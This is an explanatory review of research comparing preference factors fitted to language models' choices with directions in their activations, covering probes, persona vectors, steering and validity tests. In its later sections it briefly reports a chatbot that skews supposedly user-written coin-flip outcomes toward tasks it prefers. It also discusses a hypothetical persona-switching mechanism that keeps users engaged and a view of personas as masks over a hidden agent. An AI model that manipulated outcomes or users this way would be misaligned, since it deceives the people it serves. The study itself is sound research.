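# Do preference factors estimated from a language model's choices match directions in its activations?

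## What are a preference factor and an activation direction?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, and a chatbot is such a model trained further to act as a helpful assistant. When a chatbot is asked to choose between two tasks, its choices follow patterns. For example, it might choose writing a short story over making a spreadsheet in nine trials out of ten. Researchers call these patterns the model's preferences, but the term doesn't imply that the model feels or wants anything.

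Researchers study a language model's preferences with behavioral and internal methods. In behavioral methods, they collect thousands of the model's choices, fit a number to each option, and look for a hidden variable, called a preference factor, that explains these numbers. In internal methods, they record the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and look for a direction among them that tracks what the model prefers. Whether the factor and the direction reflect the same thing is an open question. No published study appears to have run the full test, which would mean estimating a factor across many contexts and then estimating it again while altering the activations. Existing studies each cover part of the comparison.

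Personas complicate both preference factors and activation directions. A persona is the character a model plays. By default this is a helpful assistant, but a prompt or further training can set up a different one. The same network makes different choices when its prompt describes a villain.

### From choices to utilities

Fitting numbers to a language model's choices on a large scale goes back to Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, a paper led from the Center for AI Safety. They collected 500 one-line outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and showed a model two at a time, asking which it would prefer and allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they presented pairs in both orders and combined the counts.

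The counts then go into a model that the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone devised in 1927 for human comparisons. Thurstone's idea was that the value of an option wobbles. Each time option i comes up, its value is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, so the chance that i beats j is

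P(i over j) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the observed choices. The fitted μ is the option's utility.

If a model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, its choices form a cycle that no set of utilities can reproduce. A good fit therefore itself shows that the model's choices are largely consistent with one another. For the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the chance of a cycle among three sampled outcomes was below 1%.

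This method takes many questions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked a model about every pair of 144 scenarios ten times, for a total of 102,960 queries. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection, fitted the utilities, and then asked more about pairs whose utilities were close and whose members had been compared few times. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied the method to tasks instead of states of the world. Their models chose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 tasks that contains about 18 million pairs.

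Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every μ, or doubling every μ and every σ, doesn't change the probabilities the formula gives. Each persona is fitted separately and so has its own scale, which means that the utilities of two personas can't be compared directly. Gilg and colleagues therefore standardize the utilities within each persona before comparing them topic by topic.

The normal distribution is also partly a convenience. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that the ordinary way of sampling a model's next word is exactly a random-utility model with a different noise curve, the Gumbel distribution. Its utilities are the logits, the raw scores that the network assigns to each possible next word, which can be read directly from any model whose internals are open. The two noise curves give similar probabilities except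 at the extremes. Their experiments with investment portfolios raise a more serious worry. The models' ranking of the portfolios was fairly stable, but the strength of preference shifted when an option moved to another place in the menu or when a clearly inferior third option was added. If this holds beyond portfolios, the order of fitted utilities is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

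### One factor, three personas

A set of utilities describes one persona in one context. A preference factor is a claim about many contexts at once: a single unobserved variable accounts for what the choices in all of them have in common. With one factor, the claim is

u(context, option) = loading(context) × score(option) + remainder

The option score is an option's position on the factor. The loading is how strongly, and with which sign, choices in one context follow the factor. The remainder is everything else.

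Take an invented case with four tasks and three personas, and let the remainder be zero for the moment.

| Task | Option score | Assistant (loading 1.0) | Teacher (loading 0.8) | Villain (loading −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short story | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Fix a bug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| Fill in a spreadsheet | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.15 |
| Draft a scam email | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

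If the noise makes the denominator of Thurstone's fraction equal 1, the assistant chooses the story over the scam email 98% of the time, the teacher does so 95% of the time, and the villain 27%.

The four option scores and three loadings reproduce all twelve utilities exactly, even though the villain ranks the tasks in the opposite order from the assistant. A factor can therefore fit a persona's utilities perfectly even when the persona's ranking is the reverse of the factor's. The usual summary statistic, the share of variance explained, does not show this reversal. If we add unrelated variation with a variance of 0.1 to each column, the factor explains 86% of the variance in the assistant's utilities, 80% in the teacher's, 36% in the villain's and 78% overall. These percentages would be the same if the villain's loading were +0.3 instead of −0.3, because variance depends on the square of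 the loading.

A preference core is a part of the model's preferences that stays the same across personas, prompts and languages. To count as one, a factor must therefore explain much of the variance and have loadings that share a sign and are similar in size. The sizes need careful interpretation because they depend on the units. Standardizing the three columns in the table makes the assistant's and the teacher's identical and the villain's their negative, which removes the difference between 1.0 and 0.8.

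A single factor doesn't fully describe how preferences differ across real personas. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities for 500 tasks on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, under fifteen persona prompts and once with no persona prompt. They then ran a principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis and finds the axes along which the utilities vary most. The first two axes together captured 52% of the variance, so any single axis would leave at least 48% unexplained. One of the fifteen personas, a sadist labeled "evil" in the paper, had utilities that correlated negatively with those of the unprompted model. When there is more than one factor, an analyst can also rotate the axes into new combinations that fit the choices equally well, so no one axis is the uniquely correct factor.

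In the table, the tasks have scores and the personas have loadings. Psychologists more often do the reverse. *Analysis of eHealth Search Perspectives Among Female College Students* explains that the rows of the data are usually participants and the columns are variables, whereas in Q-technique the rows are statements and the columns are the participants who sorted them. *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives* describes a Q-technique factor as a weighted average ranking for a group of people who answered alike, which makes it the human counterpart of an option score.

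The common arrangement yields respondent scores, which place a model or persona on a trait such as risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured that trait in four open models with two gambling-like games and two questionnaires. In one game, the player turns over cards for a growing reward at a growing risk of loss. The number of cards a model would turn over is a score for the model, not for any card. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because people call both "the model's preferences".

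### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of what passes between the layers. The model breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer takes that list as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B, it has 5,376 numbers for each token.

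The individual numbers in an activation need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector v with as many entries as the residual stream. The position of an activation h along it is the dot product v·h, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If a model represents a property as a direction, v·h rises and falls with that property. This is an assumption about how networks store information, and it may not hold.

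One usual way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from activations. Gilg and colleagues fed each task to the model by itself, recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message, and fitted

predicted utility = w·h + b

by ridge regression. Ridge regression chooses w and b to keep the squared errors small while also paying a penalty for large weights. The penalty matters a good deal here. The probe had 4,000 training tasks and 5,376 weights, so without a penalty it could have matched every training utility exactly and learned nothing of use for a new task. They set the strength of the penalty on 1,000 further tasks and kept another 1,000 for testing. They call the weights w the preference vector. Mazeika and colleagues had already trained linear probes of this general kind, with better accuracy in larger models.

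The other usual way needs no utilities, only two piles of text:

v = average h over texts that show a trait − average h over texts that do not

Kocielnik and colleagues call this difference of means the de facto standard for steering. Its best-known use on character traits is the persona vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) credits persona vectors to Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 built on earlier difference-of-means work to make vectors from plain-language descriptions of traits such as sycophancy.

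To make a vector for a trait, the experimenter writes one instruction that encourages the trait and another that encourages its opposite, and has the model answer the same questions under both. A second language model grades the answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions for each trait and kept only answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence. The experimenter then averages the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining answer and subtracts one group's mean from the other's, separately at each layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) made an altruism vector in nearly the same way. The method works only if the model follows both instructions. When Zeng and colleagues tried to make an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the evil answers, so they had none to average.

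Preference vectors and persona vectors are made from different data. A preference vector comes from numbers attached to options, so its natural behavioral counterpart is a set of option scores. A persona vector comes from text written in and out of character, so it is closer to a respondent score. These methods don't guarantee that the two vectors point in the same direction.

### Steering

A probe shows that information about preferences is present in the activations. To find out whether the direction has any influence on choices, researchers steer: they add the direction to the residual stream while the model runs, so that

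h becomes h + a × v

where a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. If v has length one and also serves as the probe, its reading at that layer goes up by exactly a. That much is arithmetic. The experiment lies in whether the choices change as well, and whether they change more than under a random direction of the same size, since any large enough push will disturb a network.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between studies because the studies use different scales. Gilg and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual vectors and report results for strengths up to 0.06. Kocielnik and colleagues measure it in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. Zeng and colleagues multiply the raw persona vector by up to 2.5.

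The effect of adding a vector also depends on where it is added. Gilg and colleagues add the preference vector on the tokens of one task and subtract it on the tokens of the other. In the table above, an effective intervention of this kind might raise the spreadsheet's utility from −0.5 to 0.5 for the assistant, level with the bug fix, without changing the utilities of the other tasks. Zeng and colleagues instead add a persona vector on every pass through the network, whatever the text is about, which acts on the respondent rather than on one option's utility.

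A push on the respondent changes choices only if it affects the tasks' utilities unequally. If it raises every task's utility by the same amount, that amount cancels from every difference and no choice changes. A push can affect the tasks unequally by changing the respondent's loading. For example, changing the villain's loading from −0.3 to 0.8 gives it the teacher's preferences, while all four option scores stay the same. An experimenter who looks only at a few changed choices cannot tell a change in the loading from a change in the scores.

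If a model chooses by comparing internal ratings of its options, the fitted utilities estimate those ratings. A direction that represents the ratings should then predict the utilities, and steering along it should change them. But a good fit and an accurate probe don't establish that the model chooses this way. Utilities will fit any consistent chooser, however it makes its choices, and a probe can predict them from something that only correlates with preference, such as how harmful a task is.

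Even when the network uses a concept, the best direction for reading it may differ from the best direction for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Suppose a concept raises the first entry of h by 1 and doesn't affect the second, and the noise in the two entries has variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best linear probe is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting 0.8 times the second entry cancels much of the noise in the first. This probe detects the concept better than the difference of means does, but adding it to h also lowers the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept.

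Sadeghi and Becker built a graded series of directions between those two extremes and tried each one for reading and for steering, holding side effects on unrelated text constant. Across three models, two concepts and ten depths, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result applies to preferences only by analogy. The gap between a probe and the difference of means is also sometimes small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine between the two. A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For compassion, the cosine averaged 0.98 or more in both models tested. For honesty, it fell to 0.80 in one of them, where the activations for honest and dishonest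 text overlapped more.

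## What would a match or a mismatch show about a stable preference core?

A match between a direction in a model's activations and the utilities fitted to its choices has at least four possible explanations. One is that the direction represents what the model values, whichever persona it plays. The most common tests don't distinguish between all of these explanations.

On the common core account, the network rates the same options highly in every context. On the common scale account, one direction represents how good an option is by the current persona's standards. On the separate machinery account, each persona has its own preference direction, so a direction found while the model plays the assistant has no particular meaning when it plays a villain. On the correlated property account, the direction tracks a property that usually accompanies preference, such as harmlessness, truth or compliance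 with the prompt.

### Shared values and a shared scale

In the example with four tasks, the villain's loading of −0.3 reversed the assistant's ranking. Imagine that a researcher finds a direction that tracks the assistant's utilities, then has the model play the villain and reads the same direction again. Her readings depend on what the direction carries:

| Task | Villain's utility | Reading if common core | Reading if common scale | Reading if harmlessness |
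|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short story | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Fix a bug | −0.15 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 1 |
| Fill in a spreadsheet | 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Draft a scam email | 0.3 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correlation with villain's utilities | | −1 | 1 | −0.73 |

If the direction carries a common core, the readings are the same as for the assistant, and some later step in the network has to reverse them before the villain chooses. If it carries a common scale, the readings follow the villain's own order of preference. If the villain's preferences rely on separate machinery, the readings would not be systematically related to the villain's utilities.

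If one direction works for many personas, the model need not have stable preferences. The network may just have one way of representing how much the current persona likes something. The assistant and the villain could then share a direction without sharing values, just as two shoppers can both think in dollars and want none of the same things. They would share values only if the direction carried a stable preference core.

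In this example, even a common core would be hard to detect from the model's choices. The villain's loading is negative, so the factor doesn't qualify as a preference core in those choices. The core would exist only inside the network, as a ranking that the villain's behavior contradicts.

Gilg and colleagues built their transfer test around this distinction. For each persona, they compared the accuracy of a probe trained on the assistant with a baseline, the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the persona's. If the probe tracks only what the assistant prefers, it should do no better than the baseline. When the baseline is negative, however, random error can raise the probe's score by pulling the correlation toward zero. In the example, a noisy reading of the assistant's values might correlate with the villain's utilities at −0.7, above the baseline of −1. For a persona with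 reversed preferences, the informative result is therefore a clearly positive correlation, which fixed values plus random error can't produce. They found a positive correlation for their evil persona.

Steering separates a core from a scale less reliably. The villain starts out choosing the scam email over the story 73% of the time. A researcher then adds 1 to the reading for the scam email and subtracts 1 from the reading for the story. If the readings are on a common scale, the villain's utilities become 1.3 and −1.3, and it chooses the scam email more than 99% of the time. If the villain instead multiplies a common core by −0.3, both readings become 0 and it chooses the scam email 50% of the time, so raising an option's reading makes the villain less likely to choose it.

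But a villain prompt might add to the core instead of multiplying it. The story's utility would then be 1 − 1.3 = −0.3 and the scam email's −1 + 1.3 = 0.3, the same as before. The push would have the same effect as on a common scale, and the villain would again choose the scam email more than 99% of the time. A direction that steers every persona the same way is therefore compatible with both accounts. A better test is whether the reading for an unchanged option changes when the persona does.

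### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations for a direction found in the default assistant:

| Test | Common core | Common scale | Separate machinery | Correlated property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the assistant's utilities | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds where the property and preference go together |
| Steering the assistant's choices | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the property influences choices |
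| Removal | Every persona loses the shared part of its preferences | Every persona chooses less consistently | Only the assistant is affected | Little changes, or the model loses something else |
| Transfer to the villain | Readings keep the assistant's order | Readings take the villain's order | Readings are unrelated to the villain's utilities | Readings follow the property |
| Separation from similar properties | Readings follow the shared preferences | Readings follow the current persona's preferences | Readings follow the assistant's preferences | Readings follow the property |

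Prediction and steering within the assistant are the easiest tests to run, but a model would pass them whether it had a common core, a common scale or separate machinery. Transfer tests best distinguish these three possibilities.

Transfer can't rule out a correlated property, however, because such a property can look like either a core or a scale. Harmlessness can look like a core because its readings correlate with the assistant's utilities and don't change with the persona. In the example the correlation is 0.73, even though three of the four tasks have the same reading. A villain's prompt asks for scams, so a direction that tracks compliance with the prompt reverses along with the villain's preferences, as a scale would. Only the separation test can rule out these properties.

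### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of intelligence or anxiety, which also aim to measure something that nobody can observe directly. They call this problem construct validity, a term from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Cronbach and Meehl held that a test's meaning depends on how its scores relate to other things, and they called the web of expected relations a nomological network. For a preference vector, the network might include the expectations that a task's reading rises when a prompt makes the persona fond of the task's subject and stays the same when the task merely gets longer.

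Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that nobody therefore knows how valid many popular measures are.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and correlating all the results. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do (discriminant evidence). Comparing a preference factor with a direction is a convergent test. Suppose the direction's readings correlate at 0.80 with the fitted utilities but at 0.85 with people's ratings of how harmless each task is. The convergent result looks good, but "harmlessness vector" would describe the direction better.

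One result can sometimes count as either kind of evidence. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found also separates true statements from false ones. They present this as a sign that it generalizes beyond tasks, since an honest assistant should evaluate true statements more favorably. A skeptic could object that the vector just tracks truth, or assent. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector's readings reversed when the prompt described a pathological liar, which helps separate preference from truth. But a liar both prefers and asserts false statements, so the reversal doesn't separate preference from assent.

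Compliance with the prompt is also hard to separate from preference. Gilg and colleagues argue against a compliance explanation partly from steering. If their vector strengthened compliance, it should push the evil persona toward harmful tasks wherever they apply it. Instead, when they added it to the tokens of a benign task, the evil persona chose the benign task. This is good evidence against a general boost to compliance, but the vector could still mark a task as the one the instructions call for, which would also make the model choose that task. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation based on instruction-following, or on how much a task stands out in its context. Personas that come from fine-tuning are a better check, since there is no persona prompt for the model to comply with.

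*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, presents a stricter standard than correlation, based on a causal theory of validity that Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004. On this theory, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. With language models, researchers can come unusually close to checking the second condition by treating a direction as a candidate for the attribute and testing whether steering along it changes the fitted utilities.

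Lin also warns about "measurement phantoms", statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. Training can make a model endorse nearly everything that sounds socially desirable. Its answers to questions about different traits then correlate, and a factor analysis produces a single general factor. A large first factor in a model's choices could arise the same way.

In a similar case involving tests of ability, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted a factor model to the benchmark scores of many language models and got one dominant factor. This factor appeared to reflect the models' size rather than general ability, because it disappeared when Kearns included size in the analysis. The equivalent step for preferences would be to account for how harmful, long or difficult each task is, and then see whether a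 factor remains.

### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

A mismatch might mean that the model has no stable core, but it might also come from the measurements. If the utilities or the readings are noisy, the correlation between them shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of utilities × reliability of readings)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.7, a perfect match would show up as a correlation of only 0.7. Model answers can be quite unstable. Lin describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg reversed many of GPT models' moral preferences by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

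Researchers can estimate how noisy the utilities are by fitting them twice from separate choices. They can also train a new probe on the persona where transfer failed, as Gilg and colleagues did for each of their personas. If the new probe predicts that persona's utilities well and the assistant's probe doesn't, noise in the utilities can't fully explain the failed transfer. If both probes fail, the comparison gives little evidence about whether the personas share anything.

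The researcher might also have looked in the wrong layer. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues chose layer 32 for reading preferences, but steering worked best at layer 23. A direction from one layer could fail a test that a direction from another would pass.

Alternatively, the network may encode preferences, but not along a single direction. Suppose one entry of the residual stream holds an option score s, and another holds p, which is 1 for the assistant and −1 for the villain. Each persona's preference for the option is p × s. No direction can give this product, because projecting onto a direction gives only a weighted sum of the entries. A linear probe trained on both personas together would fail, even though the activations contain both s and p.

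If a later layer computes the product and writes it to a third entry, a linear probe on that layer will succeed. The researcher would then be right to report both a common core in the earlier layer, where s is the same for both personas, and a common scale in the later layer.

If two entries in a model's activations always hold the same number, the assistant's probe could read one while the villain's probe reads the other. The two directions would be perpendicular, but their readings would be identical. So different directions don't show that two personas have separate machinery. Gilg and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.09 between the probes they trained on different personas, and they warn against concluding that the underlying features differ. Such copies can also hide a direction's role in a removal test, because the model can still use the second entry after the researcher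 deletes the first.

### Whose preferences would they be?

The four accounts bear on a broader disagreement about what a chatbot is. One position is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out in *The Persona Selection Model* for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A language model is first trained to predict text, and to do this well it has to simulate the many characters in that text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, the preferences that users see belong mainly to the Assistant, roughly as Hamlet's wishes belong to Hamlet.

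Marks and colleagues argue that later training probably reuses the machinery for simulating characters, because that machinery can already represent agents with many different goals, and adapting it is simpler than building something new. This fits well with a common scale, because a network that simulates many characters could be simpler if it represented "what this character wants" in the same way for all of them, with the context determining what each one wants.

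The opposing view treats personas as masks worn by one underlying agent, often drawn as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. In this view, the agent plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. This suggests that the personas share a common core, but that core may not resemble the Assistant's preferences.

That qualification limits what a test by Gilg and colleagues can show. They took probes trained on one non-Assistant persona, applied them to another, and checked whether the predictions leaned toward the Assistant's utilities. The predictions did so about as much as they leaned toward several other personas' utilities. This is evidence against a core of Assistant preferences, but the test could have missed an alien core, because nobody has a list of alien utilities to compare the predictions with.

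What Marks and colleagues call the operating system view is at the opposite extreme from the shoggoth. On this view, the network runs the characters but has no goals of its own. One reason to hold this view is that models trained as chatbots still behave like plain text predictors outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file.

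Another of their experiments is harder to explain on a strict version of the operating system view. They wrote a user's message that promised the model one task if a coin came up heads and another if tails, and had the model continue the message from the point where the user announces the result. In one version, heads led to a probability puzzle and tails to a plan for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same network before chatbot training usually gave each outcome about 50%. The chatbot's preferences thus affected text that was supposed to come from the user.

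This looks like a preference core that extends beyond the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations without choosing between them. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other text without any agent behind them. A preference that appears in every context therefore doesn't establish that there is an agent behind the characters the model plays.

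They also describe a case that could produce a preference factor with no matching direction. A simple mechanism might learn to switch personas, for example whenever a user seems bored. The chatbot as a whole would then tend to keep users engaged, even if no persona had that goal. A factor fitted to its behavior could capture this tendency, but a search for a direction that rates options within each persona might find nothing.

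Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which part of a language model would have a mind, if any part does. They identify three serious candidates: the model as it runs through a single conversation, a stretch of a conversation with one persona active, and the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a given persona wherever it appears.

They cite the preference vector as an example of a representation whose content depends on the persona, since the network represents the same task as having different values for different characters. They think more findings like this would support the two persona-based candidates, and evidence of mental states that don't vary with the persona would weaken them. Both co-wrote the study by Gilg and colleagues, so their assessment of its results is not independent.

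A common scale still wouldn't settle the matter in favor of personas. Beckmann and Butlin compare a change of persona to the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. Most people would say Gage remained one person with a new character. Similarly, a conversation that moves from the assistant to the villain could involve one mind whose preferences have changed.

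They also suggest that personas share much of their circuitry, because a network of limited size can represent more if it reuses its parts. This argument is weaker for larger networks, which have more room for separate machinery. Gilg and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why their results on a larger model were less favorable to sharing.

Training could eventually make the question harder to test. Developers try to concentrate a model's behavior around the helpful assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin point out that complete success would leave the model with only one persona. With no villain persona to compare with the assistant, a common core would give the same reading as a common scale for every option.

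## Does a direction in activations predict the scores fitted to choices?

For the default assistant, a direction in activations predicts the utilities fitted to the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues trained linear probes on two models, and the probes' predictions for new tasks correlated with those utilities at about 0.87 and 0.94. It is harder to establish what the probes detect, because a task's topic, harmfulness and wording all correlate with preference.

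### Early utility probes

Mazeika and colleagues ran an early version of this test on their 500 outcomes. They gave a model one outcome at a time, recorded its activations, and trained a linear probe to turn those activations into a mean and a variance for Thurstone's formula. They then measured how often the resulting utilities predicted the model's choices. In larger models, the accuracy approached that of an ordinary fit, which estimates a separate mean and variance for each outcome. Accuracy was also higher when the probe used deeper layers.

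*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which Ren and colleagues applied the method to conversations. They put two transcripts into a model's context, formatted as though the model had taken part in them, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". In twelve open models, linear probes predicted these answers with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the fitted utilities.

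That is a small gap, but the answers are reports about the past and may not match what the model would choose to do next. Even reports collected in two different ways agreed only moderately. When Ren and colleagues had 42 models rate single conversations on a seven-point happiness scale, the ratings correlated with the comparisons at 0.47 on average.

### Predicting choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues drew their 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real requests to ChatGPT (WildChat), short instructions (Alpaca), competition mathematics (MATH), requests that models tend to refuse (BailBench), and requests that put pressure on a model's values (STRESS-TEST). They randomized which task came first in each pair. The models were Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's much larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

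They estimated the utilities of the test tasks in a separate run of choices, so a chance fluctuation in one run couldn't raise the correlation. To test the probes on unfamiliar subjects as well, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained a probe on 13 of them, predicted the utilities in the remaining one, and repeated this until every topic had been left out once.

| Correlation with fitted utilities | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
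|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| New tasks on an unseen topic | 0.834 | 0.872 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance that the probe explains. In Gemma, this share falls from 75% on familiar topics to 70% on new ones, and in Qwen it falls from 89% to 76%. Some of Qwen's advantage on familiar topics therefore came from patterns that don't carry over to new ones.

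The test on unseen topics is necessary because topic alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose half of the tasks are math problems with an average utility of 1, half are harmful requests with an average of −1, and utilities within each half have a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that only detects math would correlate with the utilities at 0.89. It would look as good as the probe for Gemma, but it couldn't predict which of two math problems the model prefers.

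Leaving out a topic makes this shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it. A probe could learn from requests about hacking that the model avoids harmful requests in general, and then apply this to a new topic. Gilg and colleagues therefore needed to know how well they could predict the utilities from a task's content, without access to the model that makes the choices.

They trained a linear probe to predict the same utilities from the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder. A text encoder is a network that summarizes a passage as a list of numbers, usually so that a search engine can find similar passages. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations predicted the utilities better than this probe did, and the gap was larger on unseen topics than on familiar ones.

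This result is more impressive if the encoder is strong. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, used a much smaller encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics, while the probe on Gemma reached 0.82. A weak encoder can miss content that a large language model captures, so part of this gap may be unrelated to preferences.

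The earlier report also tested a version of Gemma trained only to predict text, before any chatbot training. Its activations predicted the chatbot's utilities on unseen topics at 0.63. The chatbot's own activations predicted them better, especially on harmful requests, security and law, sensitive fiction, math and coding. The report offers two explanations for the text predictor's success. It may already represent what the character it is writing for would value, or it may represent complex facts about tasks that happen to correlate with what the chatbot later prefers.

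The text encoder baseline also captures some evaluative information, because it learned from human writing, which is full of evaluations, and its probe was trained on the same utilities as the other probes. When Gilg and colleagues compared harmful requests with benign rewrites, the encoder separated them better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message. The comparison with the encoder therefore supports only the conclusion that a model's activations contain information about its choices that a good general summary of the text lacks. To test whether that information concerns preference, they had to change the preference while keeping the task the same.

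### The same task under a different preference

The simplest of these experiments added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt. The version in the earlier report used eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather, with six tasks about each. For every task, the researchers measured how much the sentence changed both the model's probability of choosing the task and the probe's reading. The two changes correlated at about 0.95 for tasks on the subject named in the prompt. The probe was trained on choices the default assistant made without any such sentences.

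The figure of 0.95 overstates the agreement. Half of the prompts push a preference up and half push it down, so a probe that gets only the direction of each change right will have a high correlation. Across all tasks, including those on other subjects, the correlation in the earlier report was 0.65.

In a more demanding comparison from that report, the researchers collected a full set of choices under each prompt and fitted new utilities. These correlated with the default assistant's utilities at only 0.11, but the predictions of the probe trained on the default assistant correlated with them at 0.63 and got 66% of pairs right. If the probe had reproduced the default assistant's ranking, its correlation with the new utilities would have been little higher than 0.11.

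Conflicting preferences make it harder to explain these results by the wording of the prompt. In one design, the prompt tells the model that it hates cheese, and the task is a math problem about cheese. In another, the prompt tells the model that it loves cheese and finds math tedious, or the reverse. Changes in the probe's readings correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86 in the first design and 0.88 in the second. The prompt doesn't specify how much an interest in cheese should count against boredom with math. The model's choices show how it weighs the two, and the probe's readings track those choices fairly closely.

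The smallest change was to one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. One version ends with "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" and another with "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull." Gilg and colleagues compared the two versions on 50 tasks, one of which matched the edited sentence. In Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first in 36 of 40 comparisons. According to the earlier report, it came second in the other four, behind a similar task. In Qwen, it came first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both misses involved the same math problem. Random guessing would put the matching task first about once in 50 tries.

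The task stays the same in these experiments, so its content can't explain the change in the reading, but the content of the whole prompt could. A text encoder might also register that a person who loves TED talks is being offered one. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. In a related test, an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements, so readings can change with context even in a model that isn't making the choices. The conflict experiments are better evidence, because predicting their results requires some information about how this particular model weighs one interest against another.

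### How high could the correlation be?

Part of the gap between 0.87 and a perfect correlation could come from noise in the utilities. The attenuation formula from the previous section, which corrects a correlation for unreliable measures, gets simpler here. A probe gives the same reading each time it receives the same activations, so only the utilities are noisy:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of utilities)

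In the earlier report, the researchers repeated the whole set of Gemma's choices three times, and the new utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94. If we take this as the reliability, the ceiling is √0.94, or about 0.97. The observed correlation was 0.86, which becomes 0.86 / 0.97 = 0.89 after correction. The probe would then account for about 79% of the stable variance in the utilities, so noise explains only a small part of the shortfall.

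The rest could come from information that the activations hold in a form no linear probe can decode. It could also come from considerations that arise only when the model compares two tasks, since the probe uses activations from each task alone.

A reliability of 0.94 also gives little information about how the utilities would change if the question changed. The model was asked in the same way in every run, so any distortion from the wording would recur each time without lowering the reliability. The menu effects that Buchanan and Foster found in portfolio choices are distortions of this kind.

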